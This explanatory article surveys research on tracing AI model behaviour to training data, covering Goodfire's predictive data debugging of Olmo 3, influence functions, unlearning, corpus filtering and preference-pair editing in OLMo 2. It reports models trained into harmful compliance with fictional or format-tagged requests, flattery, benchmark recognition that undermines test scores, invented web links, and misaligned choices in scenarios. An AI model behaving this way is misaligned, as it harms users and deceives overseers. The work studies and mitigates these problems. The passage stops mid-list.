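Goodfire's method, predictive data debugging, uses the model itself to read the data. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) applied it to the 260,000 pairs in Dolci, Ai2's public preference data for Olmo 3 Instruct. The main experiment used Llama 3.1 8B, which the researchers first fine-tuned on Ai2's published examples.

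The method relies on a mathematical result about preference training. In theory, the best possible outcome of the training gives each answer a new probability of

new probability ∝ old probability × exp(reward ÷ β)

where the reward is higher for the kind of answer that the data prefers, and β controls how strongly the training holds the model to its earlier behaviour. Bhalla and colleagues assume that the reward is a sum of contributions from separate concepts, such as politeness or the use of tables. Suppose β is 1 and including a web link adds 0.7 to the reward. Since exp(0.7) is about 2, training would double the probability of an answer with a link relative to an otherwise equal answer without one. To predict what the model will learn, the researchers therefore look for concepts that distinguish the preferred answers from the rejected ones.

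They find the concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into thousands of features. Each feature tends to become active on a particular kind of text, such as an apology or a passage about religion. The main version of the method then works as follows:

1. Run every preferred and rejected answer through the model before preference training, and record which features are active.
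2. Group features that tend to be active together. This gave 814 groups, each standing roughly for one concept.
3. Sort the pairs into 512 topics, using the features active in either answer and ignoring which answer the data prefers.
4. For each pair and each concept, count the features that are active on more than 1% of the words or word pieces in the preferred answer but not in the rejected one. Subtract those for which the reverse is true, and divide by the number of features in the group.
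5. Compare the average score within each topic with the average elsewhere in the dataset.

For example, a group might contain ten features associated with refusing a request. If four are active only in the rejected answer and one is active only in the preferred answer, the score for that pair is (1 − 4) ÷ 10, or −0.3. If the scores average −0.3 for pairs about violent fiction and 0 for other pairs, the data discourages refusals specifically on violent fiction.

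The comparison in the last step matters because preferred answers may be longer, which would make many features more active in them whatever the topic. The researchers also sort pairs into topics without using the preference labels, since otherwise they would be grouping pairs by the difference they want to test for.

A second version of the method starts by finding prompts that share a concept, then compares the preferred answers to them with the rejected ones. It is better suited to detecting habits that appear only in response to an unusual request.

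### How accurate the predictions were

To check the predictions, Bhalla and colleagues ran the preference training. They gave prompts from Dolci to the model before and after training and measured how the features in its answers changed. They report an R², the share of the variation in the actual changes that the predictions account for, of 0.9 for the main version and 0.58 for the version that starts from prompts. They attribute the lower figure to the rarity of many prompt groups, which each make up only about 0.1% of the data, or some 260 pairs.

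An R² of 0.9 is impressive, but it means that the method explains 90% of the variation in feature changes, not 90% of what a model will do. Common changes in style can account for much of that variation, and R² doesn't measure how often the model will give a dangerous answer. The researchers also used the same features to make and check the predictions, so both would miss any change that the features don't capture.

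The test prompts also came from the training data, so the result shows that the method can predict how a model will behave on subjects its preference data covers. It doesn't show whether the method would have predicted that training on insecure code leads to hostility in unrelated conversations. Most of what Goodfire predicted was present in the examples, which is the main reason its success doesn't contradict the researchers' poor results in the Transluce study.

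*Predictive Data Debugging*, Goodfire's own account of its work, describes another test. The researchers altered some of the training data so that answers mentioned goblins, and the resulting model mentioned them in about half of its responses. Goodfire says the method identified the problem and fixed it. The test is better evidence that the method can fix a problem than that it can find one. According to the paper, the researchers built their goblin detector from separate examples with and without goblins, so they already knew what they were looking for. They had also altered about 5% of the data, enough for most people reading it to notice.

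Goodfire is building the method into Silico, a product it sells to model developers, so independent tests would be valuable. The public data makes them possible, but anyone repeating the work would have to find out which layer of the model the features came from and which collection of text was used to train the autoencoder, because the main text and the appendix differ on both.

### Weakened refusals and dead fish

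The Dolci pairs that encourage harmful compliance were one of the stronger patterns the method found. Many present the request as fiction. In one, the prompt sets up an imaginary world without ethics and asks for help finding a drug dealer. The preferred answer complies and the rejected one refuses.

The training had the predicted effect on Olmo, and Bhalla and colleagues found the same rise in compliance in Llama models with 8 and 70 billion weights. The largest model was trained on an older Ai2 preference dataset, so the problem isn't unique to Dolci. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement. The data seems to have discouraged refusals in general, and fictional requests are one of the clearest examples.

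Anyone who read these pairs would probably have guessed their effect. The method added a way to find them among 260,000. A cluster that Goodfire calls very unwelcome shows this even more clearly. Its prompts ask for fan fiction about characters who relax in a pond and pass gas, killing the fish. The preferred answers describe the scene in detail, and the rejected ones politely decline. After preference training, the model readily wrote such stories. Developers would be unlikely to think of testing for this, but the behaviour was easy to predict from the examples.

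Using the version that starts from prompts, the researchers found three more habits that training strengthened. The model flattered users who asked pseudo-profound questions about physics, although general tests of flattery showed little change. It got better at recognising which public test a question came from, which could make its test scores less trustworthy. It also added more web links to answers on sensitive topics, and nearly all the links the researchers inspected were invented.

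Predicted problems were harder to fix than to find. For refusals, the researchers got the most consistent results by changing the reward during training to favour refusing harmful requests. For the fish stories, flattery, test recognition and invented links, their best fixes reduced the behaviour on average, but only the reduction in invented links was statistically significant.

The fish stories show one reason for this. The researchers removed the matching preference pairs, but training still strengthened the habit somewhat. Because Ai2 also publishes the data from earlier training stages, they could find a likely reason, which was a much larger group of similar stories in the supervised fine-tuning data. A prediction based on the preference data alone would have underestimated the habit's persistence.

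The concepts also aren't separate, although the theory assumes they are. When the researchers discouraged one formatting habit, such as bold text, the model often used fewer tables and emojis too. The method is therefore more reliable at identifying what a dataset rewards than at predicting the effect of changing the dataset.

Most of this work didn't need a fully open model, which matters for the central question of openness. Llama 3.1's pretraining data is secret, yet the researchers could predict what preference training would do to it. They needed the preference pairs and the weights from just before that stage. According to Ai2, Goodfire researcher Ekdeep Singh Lubana credited access to the individual preferred and rejected answers with making the predictions possible.

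### Whether machine readers can close the gap

Auditors can read public training data but may still be unable to foresee its effect on a model. Automated reading helps most when the difficulty is the amount of text. The fish stories were easy to read, and the method helped by bringing them to someone's attention. Even so, 814 concepts and 512 topics make more than 400,000 combinations, so the researchers rank them, have a language model label them and then browse the results, and a person still has to notice that something is wrong.

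It is less clear how well models do when the data is hard to interpret. In the Transluce study, all three automated readers failed to pick the intended behaviour from the eight options for 20% of the datasets. When a model made four guesses without a list, none matched in 19% of cases. Larger models were not reliably better, so progress in AI alone may not solve the problem. The datasets that the models got wrong also tended to be the hardest for people, which limits how much an auditor would gain by using both.

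Goodfire argues that using a language model to read a dataset yields only a guess about what another model will learn from it, whereas its own method measures this directly. The argument is plausible, particularly for subliminal learning, where the text contains nothing an ordinary reader could detect. But the method as tested compares preferred answers with rejected ones, and pretraining documents don't come in such pairs. Ye and colleagues list the method among those that could be tested on their collection, which would be a much harder test than predicting changes within Dolci.

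The computation required also limits how much pretraining data an auditor can have a model read. Processing a text takes a model roughly a third of the computation needed to train it on the same text, so having a 32-billion-parameter model read all of Olmo 3's pretraining data would take about a third of the computation used to pretrain the 32B Olmo 3. A large laboratory could afford this, but most outside auditors could not.

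For small datasets, an auditor can train a small model on the data and observe its behaviour instead of predicting it. Ye and colleagues' results give some support to this approach, because most effects they found in a model with 1.7 billion weights also appeared in larger ones. But among the datasets that all three automated readers got wrong, only 53% had the same effect in all five other models. The team also started from effects in the small model, so the results don't show how often such a trial would miss an effect that appears only in a large one. The auditor would also still have to think of a prompt that reveals the effect, such as a request for a story about fish.

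## Attributing behaviour to pretraining documents

Attributing a behaviour to a document means estimating or testing how the behaviour would differ if the document had been absent from the training data. Text matching can show that a document shares words with a model's answer, but not that the document affected the answer.

### Comparing with a corpus that lacks the document

Suppose an auditor suspects that a blog post made a model more likely to give a certain answer. The post's effect is

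effect = behaviour after training on the whole corpus − behaviour after training on the corpus without the post

The behaviour has to be measurable, for example as the probability of the answer or a test score. Because chance affects every training run, each side of the subtraction should be an average over many runs with different random seeds.

To test what happens "without the post", the auditor also has to remove every copy of it. Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) found in *Capability Provenance in Language Models* that the 3.87 billion entries in Olmo 3's pretraining mix contain about 1.26 billion distinct documents, because Ai2 repeated the ones it rated highly. Removing one copy of a post and leaving two others might change nothing. The auditor also has to decide whether a lightly edited version on another site counts as a copy.

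Nobody can run this test for every document. In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on about 550 billion tokens each. Each run took about 20,000 H100 GPU-hours, which would cost about $40,000 at $2 an hour. One such run for each of 1.26 billion documents would cost about $50 trillion, before any repeats with different seeds.

The repeats would be essential, because a single document's effect is usually tiny and would be lost among the random differences between runs.

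### Estimating the effect without retraining

An influence function estimates how a trained model would differ if a document had been missing from its training data, using only calculations on the finished weights. Statisticians have used the idea since the 1970s. Anthropic describes it as a top-down way to study models because it starts from their behaviour instead of their internal parts.

The calculation uses gradients and a Hessian. A gradient lists, for each weight, how quickly the loss rises as that weight increases. The Hessian, H, is a table of how quickly each entry in the gradient changes as each weight changes, so it describes how sharply the loss curves. Let d be the gradient of the loss on the document, q the gradient of the loss on the answer under investigation, and n the number of training documents.

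1. Assume that training stopped at the weights with the lowest possible average loss. The average gradient there is zero, since otherwise a small adjustment would reduce the loss further.
2. Removing the document takes its share, d ÷ n, out of that average. This leaves a gradient of −d ÷ n, so the old weights are no longer the best.
3. Moving the weights by a small amount Δ changes the average gradient by about HΔ. The new best weights are where this cancels the leftover gradient, so HΔ = d ÷ n and Δ = H⁻¹d ÷ n.
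4. The loss on the answer then changes by about q · Δ, which means multiplying the matching entries of the two lists and adding up the results.

Putting these together gives

predicted change in loss = (1 ÷ n) × q · H⁻¹d

A positive result means that removing the document would raise the loss on the answer, so the document made the answer more probable. The inverse Hessian, H⁻¹, converts the document's gradient into the change in the weights that removing it would cause. This change is very small in directions where the loss curves sharply, because moving the weights further would raise the loss on other documents, but the same gradient produces a large change where the loss is nearly flat.

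### A model with one weight

A toy model only continues the phrase "a cup of", with either "tea" or "coffee". It trains on 100 documents, where the phrase is followed by "tea" in 80 and "coffee" in 20, and learns to give "tea" a probability of 0.8. Its single weight is the log-odds of "tea", which is the natural logarithm of 0.8 ÷ 0.2.

For this model, the gradient of the loss is −0.2 on a tea document and 0.8 on a coffee document, and the Hessian is 0.8 × 0.2, or 0.16. The auditor wants to know how the documents affect the loss on the answer "tea", so q is also −0.2. For one tea document, the formula gives (1 ÷ 100) × (−0.2) × (1 ÷ 0.16) × (−0.2), which is 0.0025. Retraining such a small model is easy, so the auditor can compare the estimates with the true changes in loss.

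| Documents removed | Estimated change in loss | Change after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 1 tea | +0.0025 | +0.0025 |
| 1 coffee | −0.0100 | −0.0101 |
| 40 tea | +0.10 | +0.18 |

A coffee document has four times the influence of a tea document, in the opposite direction, because the model already assigns tea a higher probability and so has a larger prediction error on coffee.

The example also shows why the Hessian is necessary. Adding 9,900 documents that mention neither drink leaves the probability of "tea" at 0.8 and the effect of one tea document unchanged. It raises n to 10,000, which on its own would shrink the estimate a hundredfold, but it also reduces the curvature a hundredfold, to 0.0016. The two changes cancel, so the estimate is still 0.0025.

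Influence functions describe small changes, so adding up their estimates can be misleading. In the last row of the table, the sum of 40 accurate estimates is little more than half the true effect of removing the 40 documents together.

### Approximations for large models

A model with 7 billion weights has a Hessian with 49 billion billion entries, far too many to store, so most researchers keep the influence function formula and replace the Hessian with something simpler. In *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-free Data Attribution*, Kreer, Wu and colleagues note that the Hessian of a large network also has no proper inverse, because the weights can move in some directions without changing the loss. They avoid the inverse by averaging over many sets of weights close to the trained ones.

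One replacement is EK-FAC, short for eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature. It treats each layer separately and assumes the layer's curvature can be built from two small tables, one describing the layer's inputs and the other the gradients at its outputs. A layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs has about 17 million weights, so its full curvature table would have 281 trillion entries. The two small tables have about 34 million between them. The eigenvalue correction then measures the curvature again along the main directions calculated from these tables.

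Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, were the first to use EK-FAC to calculate influence functions and the first to calculate them for language models with 810 million weights or more. They also added a constant to each layer's curvature, equal to a tenth of the layer's average, so that nearly flat directions wouldn't produce enormous estimates.

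The other common approach is to compress the gradients. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues, 2024) introduces one such method, TrackStar. The version that Matlin and colleagues used combines each component's gradient with random plus and minus signs to reduce it to 256 numbers. Multiplying two compressed gradients gives roughly the same answer as multiplying the originals. The method adjusts for curvature with an approximation of the inverse Hessian that takes less computation and is estimated from 100,000 random documents.

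TrackStar also rescales the gradients to the same length, so that long or unusual documents don't dominate the results. Its score therefore measures how closely the gradients of a document and a question point in the same direction, rather than predicting a change in loss. A document that barely changed the model can score as highly as one that changed it a lot.

Both approaches still need a gradient for every document they score, and calculating one takes about as much computation as training on the document once. Scoring a whole corpus therefore takes about as much computation as pretraining on it, so researchers work with samples. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, used 2.5 billion pretraining tokens to study how models with 7 and 35 billion weights solve simple mathematics problems. The influential documents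 tended to demonstrate a similar solution method, which suggests that the models had learned procedures instead of looking up answers.

### Social reasoning in Olmo 3

According to Ai2, research of this kind until recently happened mostly inside large laboratories that keep their data private. Matlin and colleagues, most of them at Georgia Tech, could do it from outside because Olmo 3's corpus is public. They wanted to know which kinds of writing support the model's social reasoning, its ability to work out what people want, feel or will do next.

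They classified the web pages and PDFs in the pretraining mix by 24 topics and 24 formats, which gives 576 categories such as "health news article" or "software tutorial". They took 10,000 documents from each category, or as many as they could get in the 17 smallest, for a total of 5,678,621 documents and about 10.5 billion tokens. The sample excludes documents from code repositories and other specialised sources, which make up about 13% of the corpus's distinct documents.

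Next, they calculated each document's influence on four multiple-choice tests: SocialIQA for social reasoning, ARC-Challenge for scientific reasoning, and two parts of MMLU, one for knowledge of social science and one for knowledge of science and mathematics. The whole project took about 37,000 hours on high-end processors. Narrower searches can take far less computing time. The experiments in *Influential Training Data Retrieval for Explaining Verbalized Confidence of LLMs* (2026), which look for documents that influence the level of confidence OLMo models express, took about 642 hours.

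Scores for single documents were too noisy to interpret, so Matlin and colleagues averaged them within each category. They standardised the averages for each test, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above that test's mean. Each test's 576 scores make up its profile.

SocialIQA's profile correlated with the other three at only 0.06, 0.09 and 0.22, whereas those three correlated with each other at 0.76 to 0.86 (though a figure caption in the paper gives the lower end as 0.53). SocialIQA drew more on customer-support pages, FAQs, and writing about literature and social life, while the other tests drew mainly on technical documentation.

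One category, customer-support pages about literature, stands out. These pages, mostly short questions and answers like those a book club might post, scored +16.0 for SocialIQA and between −1.9 and −7.3 for the other tests. Matlin and colleagues say that the difference between the profiles doesn't depend on any single category, but this one contributes a great deal. In a standardised profile of 576 scores, a score of 16 accounts for 16² ÷ 576, or about 44%, of all the variation. Without this category, SocialIQA's correlations with the other tests would rise to roughly 0.35, so it would still be the odd one out, but less so.

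The book-club pages also account for much of another finding, that social and scientific tests differ more in the documents behind reasoning than in those behind knowledge. The largest gap for any topic was 0.91 on the reasoning tests, for literature, and 0.63 on the knowledge tests. A topic's score is the average over its 24 formats, so the book-club pages alone contribute about 0.75 of the 0.91.

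### What under half a per cent can support

The sample covers about 0.45% of the distinct documents in the mix. This is enough to compare categories, because the precision of an average depends on the number of documents sampled and hardly at all on their share of the category. For example, ten thousand health articles are enough to estimate the average influence of health articles.

The sample can't show how much each category contributed in total. Matlin and colleagues reasonably chose to take equal numbers of documents from every category, which measures the influence of a typical document in each one. But the corpus contains only about 34,000 of the book-club pages (0.003% of the classified documents), compared with 10.7 million pieces of creative writing about literature. A category with a modest average influence can easily contribute more in total than one with an extreme average if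 it is hundreds of times as large. The profile therefore doesn't establish that social reasoning comes from literature and customer support.

The sample also cannot support claims about particular documents, since the team left more than 99% of them unscored. An auditor who suspects specific documents would have to score them separately. HCAI-Lab's *Capabilibara* (2026), a guide to the project's released files, lists the individual scores for the sampled documents as public, although the paper had said that the team would withhold them to avoid exposing sensitive text. Others can therefore regroup the documents and check whether the pattern holds.

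### The unlearning test

An influence score estimates the effect of removing a document from the training data. To test the scores, Matlin and colleagues tried to make the base version of Olmo 3 7B forget influential documents. This procedure, called unlearning, trains the finished model to predict the chosen documents badly while still predicting others well. They stopped when the model predicted the chosen documents no better than it had originally predicted scrambled versions of them.

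Within each of the 24 topics, they compared forgetting the 200 documents that had the most influence on a test to forgetting random documents from the same topic. They used three random seeds, which gave 72 comparisons per test.

| Test | Accuracy before unlearning | Extra accuracy lost by forgetting influential documents (median) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| SocialIQA | 80.3% | 1.60 points | 1.30 to 2.20 |
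| MMLU STEM | 59.7% | 0.20 points | −0.03 to 0.55 |
| MMLU Social Sciences | 75.2% | 0.17 points | −0.18 to 0.42 |
| ARC-Challenge | 83.4% | −0.26 points | −0.43 to −0.09 |

The influence scores clearly identified documents that matter more than average for SocialIQA. The evidence is weak or absent for the two MMLU tests, and on ARC-Challenge the influential documents did slightly less damage than random ones. Ai2's account of the study mentions the drop on SocialIQA but not its size or the results for the other tests.

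Even the SocialIQA result is less specific than it looks, because almost any unlearning seems to lower the model's score on that test. When the team made the model forget documents chosen for their influence on ARC-Challenge, accuracy on ARC-Challenge fell by only 0.3 points on average, while accuracy on SocialIQA fell by 1.8. In another comparison, they divided the drop on SocialIQA by the average drop on the other tests. The ratio was about 9 when the model forgot influential documents about literature, and about 12 when it forgot random documents about literature. Unlearning may disturb some general ability that SocialIQA depends on.

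The size of the control set is also uncertain, because the paper describes the influential and random sets as equal in size, but HCAI-Lab's guide lists 200 influential documents and 1,000 random ones. HCAI-Lab says the larger control makes the result more impressive. That would be right if forgetting more documents always did more damage, but the stopping rule depends on how well the model predicts the set, so the effect of size is hard to guess.

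In an August 2026 revision, Matlin and colleagues report that they repeated the work on two other models with public data, Comma and DCLM-Baseline. Unlearning again had selective effects on both, but the categories that supported each ability differed between corpora. An auditor therefore can't apply the Olmo 3 profile to a model trained on different data, especially one whose corpus is secret.

### Removing biology from the corpus

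The direct test becomes practical for a large group of documents, rather than a single one, because a researcher needs only two or three training runs and the effect may be big enough to see.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) used this approach to test whether removing text about potentially dangerous biology leaves a model durably ignorant of it. They trained several 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on 500 billion tokens of web text, followed by 50 billion tokens of more concentrated material.

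Their strictest filter removed every document containing at least two terms from a list of technical vocabulary, which another language model had compiled from biology papers. This removed 8.42% of the pretraining documents and 9.36% of those used in the later training stage. A gentler version sent the flagged documents from the later stage to a trained classifier and removed only 4.96%. To keep the amount of training equal, the filtered models were trained on some of the remaining documents more than once.

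O'Brien and colleagues measured knowledge with WMDP-Bio, a multiple-choice test on biology that is harmless in itself but related to weapons. Random guessing scores 25%, and the model trained on all the data reached about 50%. The filtered models scored much lower, with no visible loss of other abilities. The team then tried to teach the filtered models the missing material by training them on up to 300 million tokens of relevant text. The models resisted for up to 10,000 training steps, more than ten times as long as models protected by methods applied after pretraining.

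This is good evidence that the removed documents caused the knowledge. It doesn't show which of them did, because the filter removed a twelfth of the corpus, including a lot of ordinary biology. O'Brien and colleagues skipped the usual post-training that turns a model into an assistant, so the experiment doesn't show whether that would have changed the result, although their retraining attack was probably a harsher test of the models' ignorance. The filtered models could still use dangerous information supplied in the prompt.

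### Adding and removing text about AI

Tice and colleagues used the same approach to study a disposition instead of a body of knowledge. They asked whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly itself. They reused O'Brien and colleagues' published pretrained model as the unfiltered baseline, which saved them most of a training run.

They compared four models, each trained on a different version of the corpus. One version was ordinary web text. Another left out material about AI and about hostile non-human characters, which made up 9.3% of the pretraining data. The other two included added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AI systems faced high-stakes decisions and chose well in one version and badly in the other.

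They then gave the models 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions, and counted how often each model, addressed as an AI assistant, picked the misaligned one. They had written synthetic documents to match the 2,671 scenarios that came from articles, but not the 1,503 that came from textbooks.

| Pretraining text | Misaligned choices, article scenarios | Misaligned choices, textbook scenarios |
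|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Badly behaved AI added | 51% | 40% |
| Well-behaved AI added | 9% | 6% |

Adding good examples had a very large effect. Memorised answers to particular scenarios can't explain it, because the effect was just as large on the textbook scenarios. The evidence that bad examples do harm is much weaker. The model trained on ordinary text scored 45%, close to the 50% expected from random guessing between two options, so it had almost no preference. Adding bad examples raised the score to 51% but changed nothing on the textbook scenarios. The rise could be partly chance, because Tice and colleagues' error bars cover different wordings of the prompt but not different training runs. Choosing between two written options is also very different from acting as an agent with real tools.

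Tice and colleagues then turned all four models into assistants, using 2.15 million conversations from Ai2's public post-training data and about 270,000 preference pairs. The good examples still helped. With a prompt asking for helpful, harmless and honest behaviour, the model trained on them chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. But the model trained on the most text about badly behaved AI now also did better than the ordinary one. They suggest that post-training can more easily suppress bad behaviour that a model has learned to represent clearly.

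An auditor who had studied only the base models would have predicted the opposite order for those two assistants. Grosse and colleagues similarly say that their influence estimates concern how a response entered the model's initial repertoire, not why the finished assistant gave it rather than another.

Adding the good examples only in the last 10% of base training gave most of the benefit. Such an experiment can start from a published checkpoint and needs perhaps a tenth of the compute of a full run. It can't show the effect of removing a document from early training, because the checkpoint has already been trained on that document.

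### Influence estimates and real retraining

Critics of influence functions doubt that the estimates match the effect of retraining without a document. The derivation assumes that training reached the lowest possible loss and that removing a document shifts the weights only slightly, and large models violate at least the first assumption. Grosse and colleagues checked their estimates against a substitute for retraining, which starts from the trained weights and calculates where they would settle if one document's importance changed, with a penalty for moving too far. A good match shows that EK-FAC approximates this substitute well, but not what a model trained from the beginning without the document would do.

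Small models allow better tests of attribution methods. *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization* (2025) compared several methods on a model with about 1.6 million weights, and EK-FAC offered the best balance of accuracy and computing requirements. The smaller Olmo 3 model has more than 4,000 times as many weights, and Grosse and colleagues found that patterns of influence change considerably with model size.

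Auditors can use inexact attribution estimates to decide which documents to test. If they then retrain the model to check, a score that is too high wastes an experiment but doesn't produce a false conclusion. These checks don't catch the opposite error, in which a document that matters gets a low score and nobody ever tests it.

Some mismatches may also reflect how models learn. Chang and colleagues found that the documents that state a fact often aren't the ones that most influence whether the model gets it right. Some influential documents only reinforced a general expectation, such as which names are common. This mismatch shrank as models grew and trained on more text. An auditor looking for the page that taught a model something may therefore find many pages that each made the answer slightly more likely, and together these may be the correct explanation.

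### Effects spread over many documents

If a million documents each contribute a millionth of an ability, removing any one of them has practically no effect, so measuring that effect correctly is useless. Reasoning may well be spread out like this, because Ruis and colleagues traced it to many demonstrations of similar procedures, and positive influence on SocialIQA was spread more evenly across categories than positive influence on the other tests.

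Auditors can instead test groups of documents, as the retraining experiments do, but the result depends on which documents they include. Tice and colleagues' filter removed both stories about evil robots and sober reports on AI research, so the fall from 45% to 31% can't be credited to either alone. Influence scores could help divide such a group into smaller ones worth testing, but adding up the scores can't replace the test, as the example of the 40 tea documents showed.

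### Forgetting and never having learned

Unlearning starts from a model that has already used the documents to build its other abilities, and it may hide knowledge without removing it. O'Brien and colleagues report that existing safeguards applied after pretraining usually fail within a few hundred steps of further training, which suggests that the knowledge was still in the model. Unlearning can also damage abilities that never depended on the documents. The loss of accuracy after unlearning is therefore a poor estimate of how much less accurate the model would have been without the documents.

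Matlin and colleagues' comparison with random documents partly addresses this problem, because both sets go through the same procedure and general damage should affect both. They say that unlearning supports the overall pattern but doesn't identify individual documents as causes or explain how they work.

Researchers should be able to measure how misleading unlearning is. O'Brien and colleagues published models trained with and without the biology documents, so anyone can apply unlearning to the first group and compare the results with the second. The equivalent for social reasoning would be to pretrain a model the size of Olmo 3 7B without the most influential pages about literature. Ai2 has published everything needed to do this, but the experimenter would have to supply the computing power.

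## Attributing behaviour to post-training examples

Post-training datasets are small enough for outsiders to change and retrain on. OLMo 2's preference training, for example, used 378,341 pairs of answers. A research group can directly measure the effect of some of these pairs by deleting them, repeating the preference training from the checkpoint just before it, and comparing the new model with the original.

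Two studies of Ai2's models took this approach in 2026 and got very different results. In the Goodfire study of OLMo 2, Xiao and Aranguri traced a harmful behaviour to part of the preference data and made it much rarer by editing that part. In a July post, *Data Filtering Works a Lot Worse Than You Would Expect*, Rosser and Lee tried to remove seven behaviours from Olmo 3 by deleting supervised fine-tuning examples, but clearly succeeded with only one.

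### A harmful behaviour in OLMo 2

After preference training, OLMo 2 7B still refuses most harmful requests. But it sometimes complies if the user adds a harmless instruction about how to write the answer, such as a word limit or a tone. Users often add such instructions, but safety tests usually leave them out and so could easily miss the problem.

Xiao and Aranguri took 120 requests of this kind from a public collection of real chatbot conversations and had the model answer each one 100 times. GPT-5-mini then scored the answers for harm. Almost none were harmful before preference training, but 7.63% were afterwards. The rate varied widely between requests, and the model complied 95% of the time with one that Goodfire gives as an example. The 32B version of OLMo 2 complied 25% of the time overall.

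The paper presents the discovery as a success for a clustering method that groups test prompts by the training pairs they resemble. Goodfire's web version, however, says the researchers first noticed the behaviour because of the requests' unusual format, and doesn't claim that clustering alone would have found it. The study is therefore better evidence that researchers can trace a known behaviour than that they can discover an unknown one.

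According to Xiao and Aranguri, Ai2 built the preference pairs by collecting several answers to each prompt from a pool of 20 models and having GPT-4o grade them against a set of criteria. The highest-graded answer became the preferred one, and Ai2 picked the rejected one at random from the rest. If one model refused a harmful request and another carried it out well, GPT-4o could give the second answer a higher grade, and the pair would then train OLMo 2 to comply.

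The researchers later identified the pairs most closely related to the behaviour and called them mislabelled, which is partly a value judgement. The five highest-ranked pairs involve crude comedy, sexual stories and a poem mocking a public figure's appearance, and some people would prefer the poem to a refusal. The resulting model also complied with other kinds of request, such as writing false claims about a business rival.

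### Ranking pairs by activation differences

When a model processes text, each layer represents every token as a list of numbers, called activations. Xiao and Aranguri use these to compare the change in the model's behaviour with the change that each preference pair encourages.

1. Take a prompt that the model refused before preference training but complied with afterwards.
2. Run both answers through the earlier checkpoint and average the activations over each answer. Subtract the average for the old answer from the average for the new one.
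3. Do the same for every preference pair, subtracting the average for the rejected answer from the average for the preferred one.
4. Rank the pairs by how closely their differences point in the same direction as the change in behaviour.

In symbols, with a standing for the average activations,

b = a(prompt, new answer) − a(prompt, old answer)

d = a(prompt, preferred answer) − a(prompt, rejected answer)

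score = (b · d) ÷ (‖b‖ × ‖d‖)

Here ‖b‖ is the length of b, the square root of the sum of its squared entries. The score is 1 if the two differences point in the same direction, 0 if they are perpendicular, and −1 if they point in opposite directions.

Suppose the activations had only two numbers, with b = (3, 4) and d = (4, 3). Both vectors have length 5, so the score is (3 × 4 + 4 × 3) ÷ (5 × 5), or 0.96. Swapping the preferred and rejected answers changes d to (−4, −3) and the score to −0.96. A pair that encouraged the behaviour would then discourage it, so the researchers tried swapping labels as well as deleting pairs. In the real data, the highest score was 0.59.

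Subtraction also removes much of what the two answers share, such as their topic. This is an advantage of preference data over supervised fine-tuning data, where each example has only one answer.

The researchers averaged b over 150 prompts because an estimate from a single prompt would be noisy. They had a Grok model write 8,000 harmful requests and kept those that led to harmful answers only after preference training and only with a formatting instruction. Then they added the average difference to the earlier checkpoint's activations as it generated answers. Harmful answers rose from 0% to 29% on requests with a formatting instruction but barely increased on requests without one. The average difference seems to capture this behaviour rather than harmfulness in general, but only retraining could show which preference pairs caused the behaviour.

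### Retraining on the edited pairs

The researchers compared their ranking with two others. One adapts LESS, which compares gradients as influence functions do, but without the Hessian. The other ranks pairs by how much more toxic GPT-5-mini judges the preferred answer to be than the rejected one. For each ranking, they edited the highest-ranked pairs, repeated the preference training and measured the harmful answers.

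| Ranking | 3,000 pairs removed | 12,000 removed | 30,000 removed | Labels swapped on 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 6.78% | 8.18% | 6.67% | 4.96% |
| Gradients (LESS) | 3.75% | 3.10% | 5.78% | 2.51% |
| GPT-5-mini | 3.48% | 3.90% | 3.61% | 3.73% |
| Activation differences | 5.13% | 3.30% | 2.86% | 1.66% |

The last row's reductions of 63% and 78% are relative to the original rate of 7.63%. Random edits are a better baseline, especially for label swapping. Swapping 30,000 labels at random cut the harmful rate by 35%, presumably because so many reversed labels weaken preference training in general. It also lowered the model's GSM8K score from 72.5% to 68.5%. Compared with random edits of the same size, the activation method reduced harmful answers by 57% when it removed pairs and by 67% when it swapped labels.

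The label-swapping result is also less steady. Swapping 12,000 labels chosen by activation differences lowered the rate only to 6.33%, and more than three-quarters of the improvement came between 12,000 and 30,000 swaps. Xiao and Aranguri suggest a minimum number of corrected pairs is necessary. Chance could also explain some of the jump, since the three random removals ranged from 6.67% to 8.18%.

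GPT-5-mini's ranking provides the strongest evidence that a few pairs caused much of the behaviour. Removing its top 3,000 pairs, or 0.8% of the dataset, cut the harmful rate by 54%, but removing ten times as many brought no further improvement. About half of the behaviour therefore depended on a small group of pairs that a model could identify by reading them, and no method eliminated the rest.

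Activation differences were the cheapest way to rank the pairs, taking 12 hours on an H100 (about $30), compared with 128 hours ($320) for LESS and $500 in fees for GPT-5-mini. But the $30 excludes finding the 150 prompts, which LESS also used. This required GPT-5-mini to score 3.2 million answers, because each of the 8,000 candidate requests needed 100 answers from each of two checkpoints, both with and without a formatting instruction. At the same price per answer as the $500 ranking, the scoring would cost about $2,100, or less if the answers were shorter. Ranking the pairs with GPT-5-mini didn't require the prompts, so it may well be the cheapest method overall for an auditor investigating a single behaviour.

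The researchers also tried removing every pair with an answer from any of four source models, chosen because their preferred answers were over-represented among the highest-ranked pairs. The most effective removal cut the harmful rate by 85%. This is weak evidence that those particular models were responsible, because the four reported rankings led to different sets of models and removing any one of these sets cut the rate by more than half. The paper gives no result for removing four models at random. The removals were also large. For the activation ranking, the four models had written the preferred answers in about 99,000 pairs, over a quarter of the dataset.

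### Seven behaviours in Olmo 3

Rosser and Lee looked for behaviours that were more common in Olmo 3 7B after supervised fine-tuning than after midtraining. They chose seven:

- using bold text and similar formatting
- presenting both sides of an issue
- referring to ethical frameworks
- leaning towards liberal politics
- favouring the Chinese government's positions
- telling users that their feelings are valid
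- refusing potentially harmful requests and redirecting the user

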